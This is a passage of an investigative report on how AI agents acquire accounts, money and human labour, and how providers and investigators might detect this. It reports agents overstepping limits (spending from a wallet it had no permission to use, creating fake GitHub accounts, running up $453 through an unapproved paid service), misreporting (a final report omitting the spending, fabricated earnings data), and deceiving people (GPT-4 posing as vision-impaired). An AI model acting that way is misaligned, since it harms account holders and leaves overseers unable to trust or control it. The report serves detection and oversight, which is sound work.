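The agent used these accounts to pressure a maintainer to further its assigned task, not to rent machines. The incident is therefore good evidence that a model will invent people without being told to, but weak evidence that models do so in order to run independently. GPT-5.6 Sol's six accounts also served its task, but they were somewhat closer to resource acquisition because the model used services of this kind to make its attack tools reachable from the internet.

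Monitoring for purchases would have missed Mythos 5's fake accounts, which were free. AISI was alerted by unusual traffic through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. In principle, AISI could also have looked for logins to accounts it had never issued, and GitHub could see one new account endorsing another's work. Either pattern can be innocent, as when a new employee reviews a colleague's code, but both are more specific than a sign-up alone. AISI later worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind, and GitHub confirmed that some of the activity broke its terms.

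The model's beliefs about the people it was deceiving are harder to establish. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated them in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by running simulated copies of the test. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. A reviewer who finds a note in a transcript that a person is probably fictional should check what the agent had seen before accepting the note as an excuse.

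Anthropic ran its own replays from a particular point in the original transcript. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Every replay started from a situation that had already led to an attack, so the 83% is not a rate for ordinary work. In the original runs, with its safeguards off and a task that was sometimes misconfigured, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions of any kind about 21% of the time. AISI (2026) found no real-world harm but still called the incident serious, and Anthropic described it as "a serious failure of alignment".

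### Verifying the agent as well as the customer

A verified customer may not know what their agent is doing, so several companies propose verifying the agent too. Harry Varatharasan, a product chief at ComplyCube, which sells identity checks, argues for this in the ITPro article. He describes an agent that buys software for a customer. The payment clears and the agent's behaviour looks normal, but the seller doesn't know who authorised the agent, what it was allowed to buy, or whether that permission still holds.

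Varatharasan wants businesses to link the customer's KYC record to a list of what the agent may do, and to use credentials that can expire or that the business can suspend or revoke. McConvey (2026), in *Agents are going rogue*, names three organizations working on the same problem: GLEIF, the foundation that oversees a global system of identifiers for companies; FIDO, an industry alliance that writes standards for logging in without passwords; and iProov, which sells face checks. Their projects include ways for a human to approve what an agent does.

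A credential of this kind could tell a cloud company which principal an agent works for, what the agent may open or buy, and when that permission ends. The company could then refuse an account that the principal had not allowed, which it can't do today, and it would know whom to contact if something went wrong. How much this helps depends on how specific the permissions are. If a principal grants a general right to open accounts, accounts it doesn't want will also pass the check. Varatharasan gives the example of an agent that drifts out of scope and renews licences nobody approved.

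The biggest gap arises when an agent uses its principal's login. If the principal's browser is already signed in, or the agent can read a saved password, the provider receives a valid human credential and has no reason to ask for an agent credential. The Cloudflare protocol has the same limitation, because Stripe vouches for the user, but that doesn't establish whether the user, an approved agent or another program on the same machine sent the request.

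Agent credentials also work best on agents that have no reason to hide. To catch the others, a provider would have to require a credential from all software and reliably detect software posing as a person, which is the problem verification was supposed to solve.

Requiring approval at the moment of the action covers part of this gap. If a provider sends a message to the principal's phone, naming the new account and its spending limit, and waits for an answer, an agent with the principal's password can't approve the request unless it also controls the phone. But waiting for approval delays the agent, and in the shortcut experiments by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, agents broke the rules far more often when the official route was blocked. People who receive twenty requests a day may also stop reading them. It would make sense to save this approval for new accounts, new payment methods and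 higher limits, and to let the agent do routine work in accounts its principal has already approved.

Neither approach would have stopped the fake reviewer on GitHub, because the account did not claim to act on anyone's behalf and no company had to approve it. GitHub could have blocked the account by requiring every user to prove their identity, but that would also shut out the many developers who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

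## Creating wallets and spending money

An agent needs a company's approval to open an account, even if the company checks only an email address. Creating a cryptocurrency wallet involves no sign-up, so an investigator usually has to start from the wallet's later transactions.

### How a wallet differs from a bank account

A bank account is an entry in a bank's books. The bank decides who may open one, records the holder's name, and can refuse a payment or freeze the balance. A wallet is a secret number, called a private key, and the address that goes with it. On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, it works roughly like this:

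1. Software picks a private key at random and calculates an address from it.
2. Anyone can send funds to the address.
3. To spend them, software signs a transaction with the private key.
4. It sends the transaction to the network, whose computers check the signature and deduct a fee.

The first and third steps need no internet connection, and an ordinary address does not appear on the blockchain until somebody uses it. The first trace outside the agent's own machine is therefore often one of these:

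- **A balance query.** The agent's software asks how much an address holds. It usually sends the question to a node provider, a company that runs computers connected to the blockchain. The provider may log the query, but the blockchain does not.
- **A funding transfer.** An empty address normally can't pay the fee for its own first transaction, so the first money has to come from somewhere else.
- **A signed transaction.** Once the network accepts it, anyone can read it.

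The funding transfer is often the most useful of these because it shows which address sent the money. An investigator can then try to find out whether that address belongs to the principal, a customer or a stranger.

Many wallets also have a recovery phrase, a list of usually 12 or 24 words from which software can recalculate the keys to many addresses. Anyone who has the words can spend the funds without touching the owner's device, as Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* explains. A randomly chosen phrase is practically impossible to guess, but some programming tools include a published example phrase so that developers can test their programs with ready-made accounts. Anyone can spend funds placed in those accounts.

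A valid signature shows that the signer had the key, but the signer may not have had permission to use it. Several parties can hold copies of the same key, so a reviewer should find out who has one and whether the principal can move the funds. Sometimes the principal can't. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents that generate their keys inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the person who launched the agent can't read, so that person can't copy the key or sign in the agent's place.

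No one can switch off an address, but the company that issues a token may be able to freeze any of that token held there. Circle can do this with USDC, a token meant to be worth one dollar.

A new wallet alone is weak evidence that an agent is acquiring resources. Developers of blockchain software often create throwaway wallets, so an agent that generates a key while working on such a project is probably testing its code. The same action during a task unrelated to cryptocurrency needs an explanation.

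### Who can read the records of a payment

| Record keeper | What it typically records | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Card issuer and card network | Card, merchant, amount, time, approval or refusal; the issuer also knows the cardholder's name | Each company sees its own part, and the cardholder sees a statement |
| Bank | Named account holder, amount, the other party's account | The bank and its customer |
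| Cryptocurrency exchange | Usually a verified identity, with logins, trades and withdrawal addresses | The exchange and its customer |
| Node provider | Where a request came from, which addresses it asked about, what it submitted | The provider, if it keeps logs |
| Public blockchain | Sending and receiving addresses, amount, fee, time | Anyone |

Authorities can often get the private records through a legal order. A principal can read only its own statements and accounts, but it can use them to check whether its agent has moved money into a wallet.

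Anyone can see transfers on the public record, but it is hard to tell who made them. If an agent's wallet receives 50 dollars from an exchange, specialists can often recognise the exchange's address, but only the exchange knows which customer requested the withdrawal. If the money came from another private wallet, there may be no company to ask, and the investigator has to trace the funds back to one.

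The records left by a failed payment also depend on the payment method. A card issuer records a refused charge. A blockchain records a transaction that fails while running, but not one that the network rejects before it runs, so some failed attempts appear only in the agent's log or the node provider's.

### The Sepolia case

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family spent funds from a wallet it had no permission to use. OpenAI described the incident on its Alignment Research Blog, according to Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto*.

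The model was in training, and its task was to update a prototype cryptocurrency trading application and deploy smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) on Sepolia, a public network for testing Ethereum software. Deployment requires a fee, paid in test tokens that have no market price.

The instructions allowed the model to deploy new contracts if it couldn't find suitable existing ones. But OpenAI "supplied no funded wallet", according to the report quoted in Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*. OpenAI also did not give the model permission to spend from any account it found.

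OpenAI withheld the wallet's address, the recovery phrase and the amount spent, so outsiders can't easily look up the transaction. But they can still infer from how Ethereum works where each step could leave a trace.

| What the agent did | Tool calls | Network traffic | Blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked for existing contracts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tried to get tokens from faucets, which give them away free | Yes | Yes | No, because it got none |
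| Wrote a script that derived addresses from publicly known recovery phrases | Yes | No | No |
| Checked the balances of 362 addresses | Yes | Yes | No |
| Derived the private key for one funded address and signed a transaction | Yes | No | No |
| Tried to send the transaction and failed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sent it through another provider and deployed the contracts | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the address that paid the fee |
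| Reported that the work was done | No, the omission shows only when someone compares the report with the log | No | No |

Qazinform's *OpenAI agent used someone else’s crypto wallet to deploy contracts* gives the order of the early steps, and CoinGape's *Sam Altman’s OpenAI Reveals Its AI Agent Stole Funds* describes the failed attempts to send.

Someone watching only the blockchain would have seen a developer account deploy a contract and pay the fee, which is a normal use of Sepolia. The balance queries were a much better sign that the agent was seeking resources on its own. An agent building a trading application has good reason to check its own address, but not hundreds of addresses that its principal never mentioned. The script was an even more specific sign, and it was visible only in the tool calls.

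After finding the account, the model wrote in its reasoning that the private key was public and that someone could steal the funds at any time. It then considered whether using the funds was ethical, and decided that they were "effectively abandoned" and that Sepolia tokens were valueless.

The model's final report covered the rest of the task in some detail. According to Qazinform, the model had followed an instruction to limit the application's order button to connecting a wallet and switching networks. The report did not mention that the model had found a funded account through a public phrase and spent from it.

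OpenAI found the incident on 25 September, 91 days later, while extending its misalignment monitoring to earlier model activity. The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since added safeguards to prevent live internet access in similar cases. The company's monitoring now covers all traffic and should alert security staff if a model gets such access.

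OpenAI could reconstruct the case because it had kept the model's log. Companies that search their records for past incidents need to keep them for longer than it takes to improve their monitoring. Amazon's default log history covers 90 days, which would have been one day too short in this case.

### Whether worthless tokens matter

It is reasonable to treat this incident as minor. Nobody lost money, and anyone who knew the phrase could have spent the tokens. The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* adds that the model moved no tokens to another wallet, so the account paid only the fee. The model did not keep a reserve for later, and it used the deployment for its assigned task. The incident is therefore weak evidence of an agent trying to become independent.

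The tokens were still useful, and the agent had failed to get any from the faucets that ration them. If the balance was just enough for the deployment, as Protos describes it, the owner may not have been able to deploy anything afterwards. Nobody has identified the owner, so the agent was only guessing that the funds were abandoned.

OpenAI concluded that the model had acted on its own judgment about harm instead of the account holder's permission. This is more serious than the loss of a few tokens, because the agent could misjudge harm when real money is involved.

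Free Press Journal points out that the same actions on Ethereum's main network would have taken real ether. But one of the reasons the agent gave itself for taking the ether was that it had no value, so the case can't show whether the agent would have taken real ether.

Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* suggests that the agent probably didn't realise it was doing wrong, since it knew it was in a test environment. The quoted reasoning shows only that the agent knew it was using a test network. That network, Sepolia, is a real public system with other users, so the agent could have known the tokens were worthless without believing that the account's owner was imaginary.

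Two other cases suggest that worthless tokens are only part of the explanation. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* describes a model that searched public code on GitHub for exposed API keys and tried to use disposable email accounts. When it couldn't get the information, it made up earnings data. An API key can be worth money because its owner may pay for each use.

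The other case involved real money. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user of its coding agent Codex describes telling several sessions to keep working until they finished their batches. When one session reached the limit of the user's fixed-price subscription, it wrote a program that did the work through OpenAI's pay-per-use service, which cost $453 in one day. The user had prohibited using ChatGPT's website but had not mentioned the pay-per-use service, because they had never considered using it.

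This is one person's account, and the agent broke no written rule. But this case and the Sepolia case both began when an agent ran out of a resource it was allowed to use. The same condition produced most of the shortcuts in the experiments by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues. A principal who asks for work that costs money should therefore either provide a limited budget or tell the agent to stop and ask. In the Sepolia task, a wallet with a small balance of test tokens would probably have been enough.

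### Paying within a web request

Some services now let an agent pay without opening an account first. x402 is a protocol for this that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, published in May 2025. Its name comes from a status code that the web's designers reserved in the 1990s for "Payment Required" and that had no standard use until then. Fireblocks' *x402 concepts* describes the exchange of messages:

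1. The agent requests something from a server, such as a page of data.
2. The server answers with code 402 and a quote that states the price, the token, the network and the address to pay.
3. The agent signs an authorisation for that amount and sends the request again with the signature attached.
4. The server verifies the signature, and once payment is arranged it supplies what the agent asked for.

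A third company, called a facilitator, can check the payment and collect it. Coinbase's *x402 Facilitator* offers a "verify" request for checking and a "settle" request for collecting.

Cloudflare's *x402* describes payments that an agent can make without an account, login session or API key. These payments don't leave several of the records that an ordinary purchase does. When an agent buys through Stripe's provisioning service, Stripe vouches for a named customer, but a seller using x402 may know only a wallet address and where the request came from. The agent still needs a funded wallet and a seller that accepts x402.

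According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), x402 payments in practice settle as authorised transfers of USDC, which look the same on the public blockchain as authorised transfers made for other purposes. The payer signs the authorisation but pays no network fee, so a wallet can start spending without ever holding the token normally needed for fees.

Some payments never appear individually on the blockchain. Circle's developer documentation describes a service that batches many authorisations and records only the net amounts there. An investigator trying to find out what one agent bought would have to ask the seller or the company that handled the batch.

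The agent's own traffic is often a better place to look. HTTP status code 402 was rare before x402, so it stands out in a log, and the steps of an x402 payment fit the five-step scale. Receiving a quote counts as looking for a resource, sending a signed authorisation counts as an attempt, and a successful response means the agent has probably obtained what it paid for. According to Coinbase's documentation, the successful response includes the settlement details, so a tool log that keeps full responses will include them.

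It is unclear how much agents use x402. Spark's *x402* repeats Coinbase's figures for April 2026: 165 million transactions, about $50 million in volume and 69,000 active agents. The average payment would be about 30 cents. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase started, and concluded that the number of transactions can't be read as adoption. The facilitator pays the network fees, and nothing on the blockchain shows who controls a payment. Someone who owns two wallets could therefore pass one dollar between them a thousand times, creating a thousand payments worth $1,000 in total, at almost no cost.

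Anyone looking for agents that act without permission faces the same problem and has to ask whether the principal knew about the wallet and had agreed to that kind of purchase.

### Automaton

Some people deliberately build agents that hold their own money. In February 2026, Conway Research released Automaton, free software for an agent that is supposed to earn enough to pay for its own computing. Conway Research describes it as a self-improving, self-replicating agent that needs no human operator and stops existing if it cannot pay.

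A person starts a copy by downloading the software and running a few commands. According to SourcePulse's *automaton by Conway-Research*, the program then creates an Ethereum wallet and an API key, and runs a "genesis prompt" that sets it to work. It repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out and observes the result. It can run commands, manage web domains, call AI models and make blockchain transactions.

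BestHub's *Automaton* lists the main parts of the code. One part monitors the agent's remaining credit and includes a mode that uses less compute. Another creates offspring and tracks their lineage. A third registers the agent under ERC-8004, a standard for giving agents a public identity on a blockchain. An agent registered this way is unusually easy to find because its address is public.

These features show what the designers intended, but not that any copy has earned enough to cover its costs. The project's 4,524 GitHub stars measure how many developers marked it as interesting, and a copy that is still running may not have spent its starting money yet. A copy that starts with $100 and costs $2 a day to run would last 50 days without earning anything.

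Better evidence would come from the complete accounts of a single copy over several months. They would have to show:

- income from customers who wanted its work, with transfers from its creator and from other copies left out;
- every cost, including any server or model use that someone else provided free or at a discount;
- enough income to cover those costs after the starting money was gone.

The wallet's public history would show money arriving and leaving, but not whether the sender was a customer or the creator using another address. It would also omit anything the creator paid for with a card.

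The available evidence suggests that the project still relies on human support. Its creator, who uses the name Sigil, reported in an update to the project's page having bought more servers for Conway Cloud, the service where the agents run. OKX's *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment* criticizes the project because the agent's "body" is open source but the system that keeps it running is closed. BestHub reports that critics think the software cannot yet do what the project envisions. A copy of the agent that buys its server and model calls from Conway Cloud depends on Conway continuing to sell them.

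Spore.fun, an older experiment that started in 2024, offers slightly more evidence about survival. Its agents have their own wallets and social-media accounts, can create successors, and raise money by launching new tokens. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* cites a study in which some agents survived and others died out under real market pressure. Selling tokens can pay for servers, but only if people want to own tokens connected with an AI experiment. Qu and colleagues note that most agents of this kind rely on one such source of income, which makes them vulnerable when a platform changes its rules.

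### What makes an agent self-sovereign

Qu and colleagues call an agent "self-sovereign" if it keeps going over time, can sustain its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and needs no ongoing human participation. They break this down into four properties:

- **Operational independence:** it can work without a person supervising it in real time.
- **Resource autonomy:** it can obtain and spend enough money, computing and services to keep running without a fixed human sponsor.
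- **Persistence:** it can move or copy itself between computers, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- **Adaptive capability:** it can change its methods or tools when conditions change.

Breaking even is not enough to make an agent self-sovereign, because only the second property is about money. A self-sovereign agent doesn't have to choose its own purpose, since Qu and colleagues analyze only agents whose developers set the main goal, such as earning revenue.

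They consider such agents a near-term possibility but acknowledge a gap in the evidence. Their examples include an agent that reportedly published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a cost of roughly one dollar an hour to run a recent model, MiniMax-M2.5. At that price, running continuously for a week would cost $168, leaving about $32 for servers, paid tools and failures. This compares one person's success with another company's cost figure, so it shows only that breaking even is plausible.

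Agents have become better at paid work since that paper appeared in March 2026. The paper cites the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. Anthropic (November 2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Qu and colleagues' main reservation still applies, because the index provides the projects. A self-supporting agent would also have to find clients, get past freelance sites' checks on automated accounts, and collect payment week after week.

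### Does self-funding set up by a person count?

Suppose a person starts a copy of Automaton, gives it $100 and tells it to support itself. The agent creates a wallet, sells a service and rents a second server with the income. This is resource acquisition, because the agent has gained control of money and compute. The agent chose what to sell and buy, but its purchases up to that point are delegated purchases because the person asked for all of this, even though nobody approved them one by one.

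Starting an agent should not count as permission for everything it does later. If it did, almost no acquisition would be autonomous, because a person starts every agent at some point. The person who started this copy authorised it to earn and spend its own money, not to use strangers' accounts. Similarly, the Sepolia agent had a legitimate task from its principal but no permission to spend from the wallet it found.

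Whether the agent had permission is also separate from whether anyone can stop it. An authorised, self-funding agent may still become dangerous if it turns to fraud because fraud pays better, one of the risks Qu and colleagues describe. Anyone investigating such an agent should therefore find out who can cut off its money and computers, as well as who launched it.

The arrangement of its wallets affects the answer. Qu and colleagues describe three possibilities for an agent that makes copies of itself:

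| Arrangement | Who gets the income | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy has its own wallet | The copy | Nothing through the wallet |
| All copies share one wallet with the developer | The developer can draw on all of it | Withdraw the funds and hinder every copy |
| Each copy has a private wallet and pays a "tax" into a shared one | The copy keeps most, and the developer gets part of the surplus | Take the tax, but not the copy's working funds |

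They expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, because developers have a reason to build them. That would help investigators, since regular transfers from many agents to the same address suggest that someone is collecting the income. If that person converts the income to ordinary money through an exchange, the exchange will usually have their name on record.

An agent can also end up with no one in charge of it without making any unusual purchase. Its developer may lose interest, lose the password or die while the agent keeps paying for the same server from the same wallet, so the payments look the same as before. A provider that suspects this can email the account's contact address and ask the owner to confirm the account, preferably in a way that requires a person, because the agent may be the one reading the email.

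## Hiring people

An agent with money can pay a person to do what it can't do itself. In the best-known example, from early 2023, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot, and the model replied that it needed help because of a vision impairment. The short version in Cox's *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker* ends with the worker supplying the answer.

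### How much the researchers helped

The full transcript in ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows that the idea of hiring someone came from the researchers. Their prompt told the model that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs, that it wanted to use 2Captcha, a service that solves them for a fee, and that its task was to hire a human to open a 2Captcha account. The researchers also supplied a TaskRabbit login, a false name (Mary Brown), a phone number, an email account and a debit card with $250 on it. The model had no browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it and described each page in text.

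The run went like this:

1. The model wrote a job description offering $20 and picked a worker from the list.
2. The worker opened the 2Captcha account in about 15 minutes, using an email address and password that the model sent.
3. The model tried to log in and met another CAPTCHA. It planned to delegate the puzzle to a second copy of itself, but a researcher replaced that step with a hint that the worker could solve it.
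4. The worker solved the puzzle from a screenshot, and the site then showed another one. This was when the worker asked about robots and the model gave its false excuse.
5. The worker solved that puzzle too. The model left a five-star review and a tip before it entered the answer, and by then the CAPTCHA had timed out.

The researchers stopped there, so GPT-4 never got into the account it had paid for. GPT-4 itself produced both the lie and the earlier reasoning that it should not reveal it was a robot. But the researchers had already given it a human name to use, so the setup encouraged it to pose as a person.

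ARC Evals allowed this much help because it wanted to explore abilities just out of reach of models at the time. For their later report, Kinniment and colleagues stopped helping agents that got stuck. The TaskRabbit run is therefore evidence of what a 2023 model could do with help, but it isn't evidence that a model would hire someone unasked.

The run also shows why it helps to check job descriptions and chats in a marketplace's records, not just job categories. TaskRabbit filed the job under "data entry", and the model used the same words in its public review. Someone searching by category would have found nothing unusual, but anyone reading the job description or the chat would have seen that the customer wanted an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service.

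### Why an agent would pay someone

The obvious reason for an agent to hire a person is to get physical work done. Krook (2026) points out in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an agent with a hired worker can move objects, drive a car, meet people and find out whether food smells bad. In *Towards a happy future with AI employers*, Andon Labs, a company that lets agents run real shops, describes how its office agent, Bengt, had to assemble a gym. Bengt found a worker online, phoned him with instructions, watched through a camera and paid him.

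Some agents also pay people to make phone calls. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) reports that an automated system hired people to call a public library and report its opening hours. The agent Bengt made its own calls, so agents may need to hire people for this less often over time.

Hiring people matters most for resource acquisition when it gets an agent accounts that require a human. HumanOps, a marketplace for agents, lists filling in forms, solving CAPTCHAs and obtaining API keys among the jobs its workers can do. An agent can therefore hire someone to get a different resource, such as an account that requires an identity check. An investigator who finds a payment to a worker should therefore find out what the worker produced.

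An agent usually needs some resources before it can hire anyone. Krook notes that an agent can use an ordinary freelance site only if its user provides a card or a login. An agent that hires someone has probably either received access to money from its principal or found another source, which deserves its own investigation.

Many agents hire people with full permission. According to Moneywise, Andon Labs gave Luna, the agent that runs its San Francisco store, a $100,000 budget and a credit card, and Andon Labs staff still approve significant purchases. Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants and hired two people. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them, with guaranteed pay. This hiring is a delegated purchase with a known budget, a person who can refuse it, and a company responsible for the workers.

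An agent hiding from a worker that it is an AI is weak evidence that it lacked permission. Andon Labs had given Bengt the job, but Bengt did not disclose that it was an AI or that it was watching. The worker guessed that it was an AI because the caller sounded like a bot.

### What a hiring marketplace records

RentAHuman, a site built for agents to hire people, opened in February 2026. Becher (2026), in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, describes how a job runs. The agent searches profiles by location and price, then messages a worker or posts a job, which the site calls a bounty. The worker does the job and uploads proof, such as a photograph with a location attached. The site holds the payment in escrow until the customer approves the work.

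Each stage fits somewhere on the five-step scale:

| What the agent does | What the marketplace may hold | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Searches worker profiles | Perhaps only an entry in its server logs | Looking |
| Posts a job or sends an offer | Text, price, number of places, time, the poster's identifier | Attempting |
| Accepts a worker | The worker's profile, messages, the escrow payment | Obtaining |
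| Receives the work | Proof, approval, any dispute | Obtaining, or using beyond the task |

The payment is usually better evidence of who the principal is than the registration. According to RentAHuman's developer documentation, an agent can register with a name and an email address and get an API key at once, with no human involved. It can also link itself to a human operator with a pairing code. But when a standard account hires a particular worker, the site returns a Stripe payment page, where somebody has to pay. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) found that payments run through ordinary cards and bank transfers. Becher also lists cryptocurrency, which may not lead to a named person.

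An agent can hold several identities on the site, each with its own identifier, so the number of posters may exceed the number of agents. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but that number is also a poor measure of activity because a profile shows only that someone registered.

### Signs of automated hiring

Mehta and Deshkumar did the most detailed study of such a marketplace. On 20 February 2026 they downloaded all 303 job posts that RentAHuman's public interface returned, covering about two weeks. The site starts each poster's identifier with a prefix that depends on how the poster logged in. They used this prefix to separate posts made through the website from "programmatic" ones, which software sends directly.

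| Channel | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Website | 204 | 67.3% |
| API, used with a key | 52 | 17.2% |
| MCP, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools | 47 | 15.5% |

Of the 303 posts, 99 (32.7%) were programmatic. A worker could not have told these from the others, because the site labelled the poster "human" on 300 posts, including all 99 programmatic ones. An investigator should therefore ask the marketplace for the login method and ignore the public label.

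Because people can use API keys too, Mehta and Deshkumar looked for three further signs of automation.

The median gap between consecutive posts was 240 seconds in the programmatic channels and 2,021 seconds on the website. If the posts had been spread evenly over two weeks, the programmatic ones would have been about three and a half hours apart and the web ones about an hour and forty minutes, so the programmatic posts were heavily bunched. But the medians pool all the accounts in a channel, so two unrelated people who happened to post a minute apart would also count as a burst. Programmatic posting was also concentrated in the first few days after launch.

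The figures for single accounts are better evidence. The busiest account published 20 posts with a median gap of 28 seconds, and another published nine with a median of 43 seconds. Nobody writes job descriptions that fast, although a person could prepare them in advance and post them with a script. Five accounts produced 49 of the 99 programmatic posts, so the study largely describes a few heavy users.

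**Reused templates.** Mehta and Deshkumar scored the similarity of each pair of titles from 0 to 1, grouped those above 0.7, and found 55 groups of near-duplicates. Some programmatic accounts repeatedly posted the same software job or phone-checking job with small changes. Ordinary employers also reuse advertisements, so reuse is a weak sign unless it appears alongside another.

**Callback addresses.** Some posts told workers to submit results to a web address where a program would collect them. A link alone is weak evidence that software wrote the post, since 20 of the 33 posts with outside links came through the website. But one system gave the address 127.0.0.1, which every computer uses to mean itself, so a worker who sent results there would have reached their own machine. A person is unlikely to write such an instruction. Most likely, software copied one of its own settings into the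 post.

RentAHuman also has a standard feature that automatically notifies a customer's server whenever somebody applies, so an agent that relies on these notifications is using the site as intended. All three signs indicate that software did the posting, but not that it lacked permission.

### What the posts asked for

Mehta and Deshkumar each read all 303 posts separately and marked those that raised a security concern. They then sorted these into six classes:

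| Class | Posts | In general terms |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | Checking a place, person or fact |
| Credential and account fraud | 8 | Opening accounts in bulk for somebody else |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | Paid follows and comments |
| Referral and promotion fraud | 5 | Signing up to financial services for a bonus |
| Identity proxy | 4 | Posing as somebody else at work or in interviews |
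| Login-code requests | 1 | Help with one-time security codes |

The 14 posts most relevant to an agent seeking resources are those for bulk accounts, login codes and sign-ups that require a KYC check. Some of the clearest fraud, including a post for bulk email accounts and one for an interview impersonator, came through the website, so a reviewer who examined only programmatic posts would have missed it.

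The largest class is also the weakest evidence that agents are acquiring resources on their own. It includes the calls about library opening hours and a request to bring a cold drink to a man outside a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. Mehta and Deshkumar treat the delivery as a security concern because an agent had specified a person, place and time with no apparent human review. The post, which Krook quotes at greater length, begins "My human David needs someone to meet him today" and reads like an errand or a stunt for the agent's own principal.

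Their measure of agreement is also doubtful. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 for the first reading, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, but they also report disagreeing on 24 posts. If about a sixth of the posts were abusive, as their final count implies, 24 disagreements would give a kappa of about 0.72. That is still reasonable agreement, but it leaves more room for borderline cases than a kappa of 0.86 would.

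Abuse of this kind predates AI agents. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that classified about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary freelance site, as abusive. Abuse in a job post is therefore weak evidence that an agent wrote it.

### The seven screening rules

Mehta and Deshkumar also wrote seven simple rules to test whether a marketplace could have caught these posts. Some search for words, and others check numbers such as the price.

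| What the rule looks for | Posts flagged | Judged abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Many places at a low price | 35 | 34 |
| Contact or payment outside the site | 18 | 18 |
| Wording about creating accounts | 8 | 8 |
| Paid social media follows | 5 | 5 |
| Shared passwords or logins | 4 | 4 |
| Secrecy or impersonation | 2 | 2 |
| Login codes | 1 | 1 |
| **Any of the seven** | **52** | **51** |

Some posts broke several rules, so the rows add up to more than 52. One false alarm in 52 is an excellent result, but it is weak evidence of how the rules would do on new posts, because Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after labelling the posts and then tested them on the same posts. They argue that finishing the labels first prevented circularity. This did mostly stop the rules from influencing the labels, though two borderline posts were labelled abusive after a rule had caught them. But Mehta and Deshkumar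 could still choose rules that caught the posts they had already labelled abusive. A fairer test would apply the rules unchanged to posts from a later month. The share of correct alerts would also fall on a site where abuse was rarer.

The six classes add up to 35 cases, but the rules table counts 51 abusive posts, so at least 16 have no class. Mehta and Deshkumar don't explain the difference. The rule about many places at a low price accounts for two-thirds of the 51, but it would also match a cheap survey or a request for holiday photographs. Until somebody explains the extra cases, it is safer to use that rule to choose posts for a person to read than to block posts automatically.

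No rule targets reconnaissance, and one would be hard to write. JURIST describes how an agent could split the surveillance of one person into small errands for different workers, each confirming one ordinary fact. Each post would look harmless by itself. A marketplace could notice the pattern only by grouping posts from the same account or payer and checking whether they concern the same person or place.

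### What the study cannot show

A programmatic post may come from a person's script, or an agent may have drafted it for a person to approve. In the public data, either would look the same as a post an agent made on its own. Software can also operate an ordinary browser and appear as a web user, so some programmatic posts may be missed. Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge both problems and treat 32.7% as a minimum for programmatic posting, but it is not a minimum for posting by autonomous agents.

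An account's name doesn't establish whether an AI agent runs it. The busiest account called itself "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor" at different times. Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026) summarises an investigation by the German newspaper Die Zeit into Memeothy, a supposed bot known for hiring people. Three people who said it had hired them admitted that they had contacted it first, and its slow replies suggested that a person was writing them. Artificial Studio sells AI tools and reports the investigation second-hand, but Becher describes a similar finding by a Wired reporter, who saw founders micromanaging supposedly autonomous bots to promote their start-ups.

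The study also can't show how much hiring took place. The 303 posts offered 12,049 places for workers. Mehta and Deshkumar's table lists 0.8% of these as filled, but figures elsewhere in their paper imply 295, or about 2.4%. Either way, nearly all the posts were unsuccessful or incomplete attempts to hire.

Reports conflict on how many jobs have been completed through the site. Becher quotes a co-founder's figure of more than 5,500 by March 2026. According to Artificial Studio, a researcher who downloaded the site's data in February found no completed bookings, and more than 400,000 duplicates among 500,000 profiles. Some jobs may have been completed after the download, but the public evidence does not confirm the co-founder's figure.

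Someone may have done the work even if a job's places are unfilled. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed the page and sent a screenshot as proof. The poster got the follow without accepting the application or paying. Of the 37 jobs the site listed as completed, 35 had no filled places. An investigator should therefore read the applications and messages as well as the list of accepted workers.

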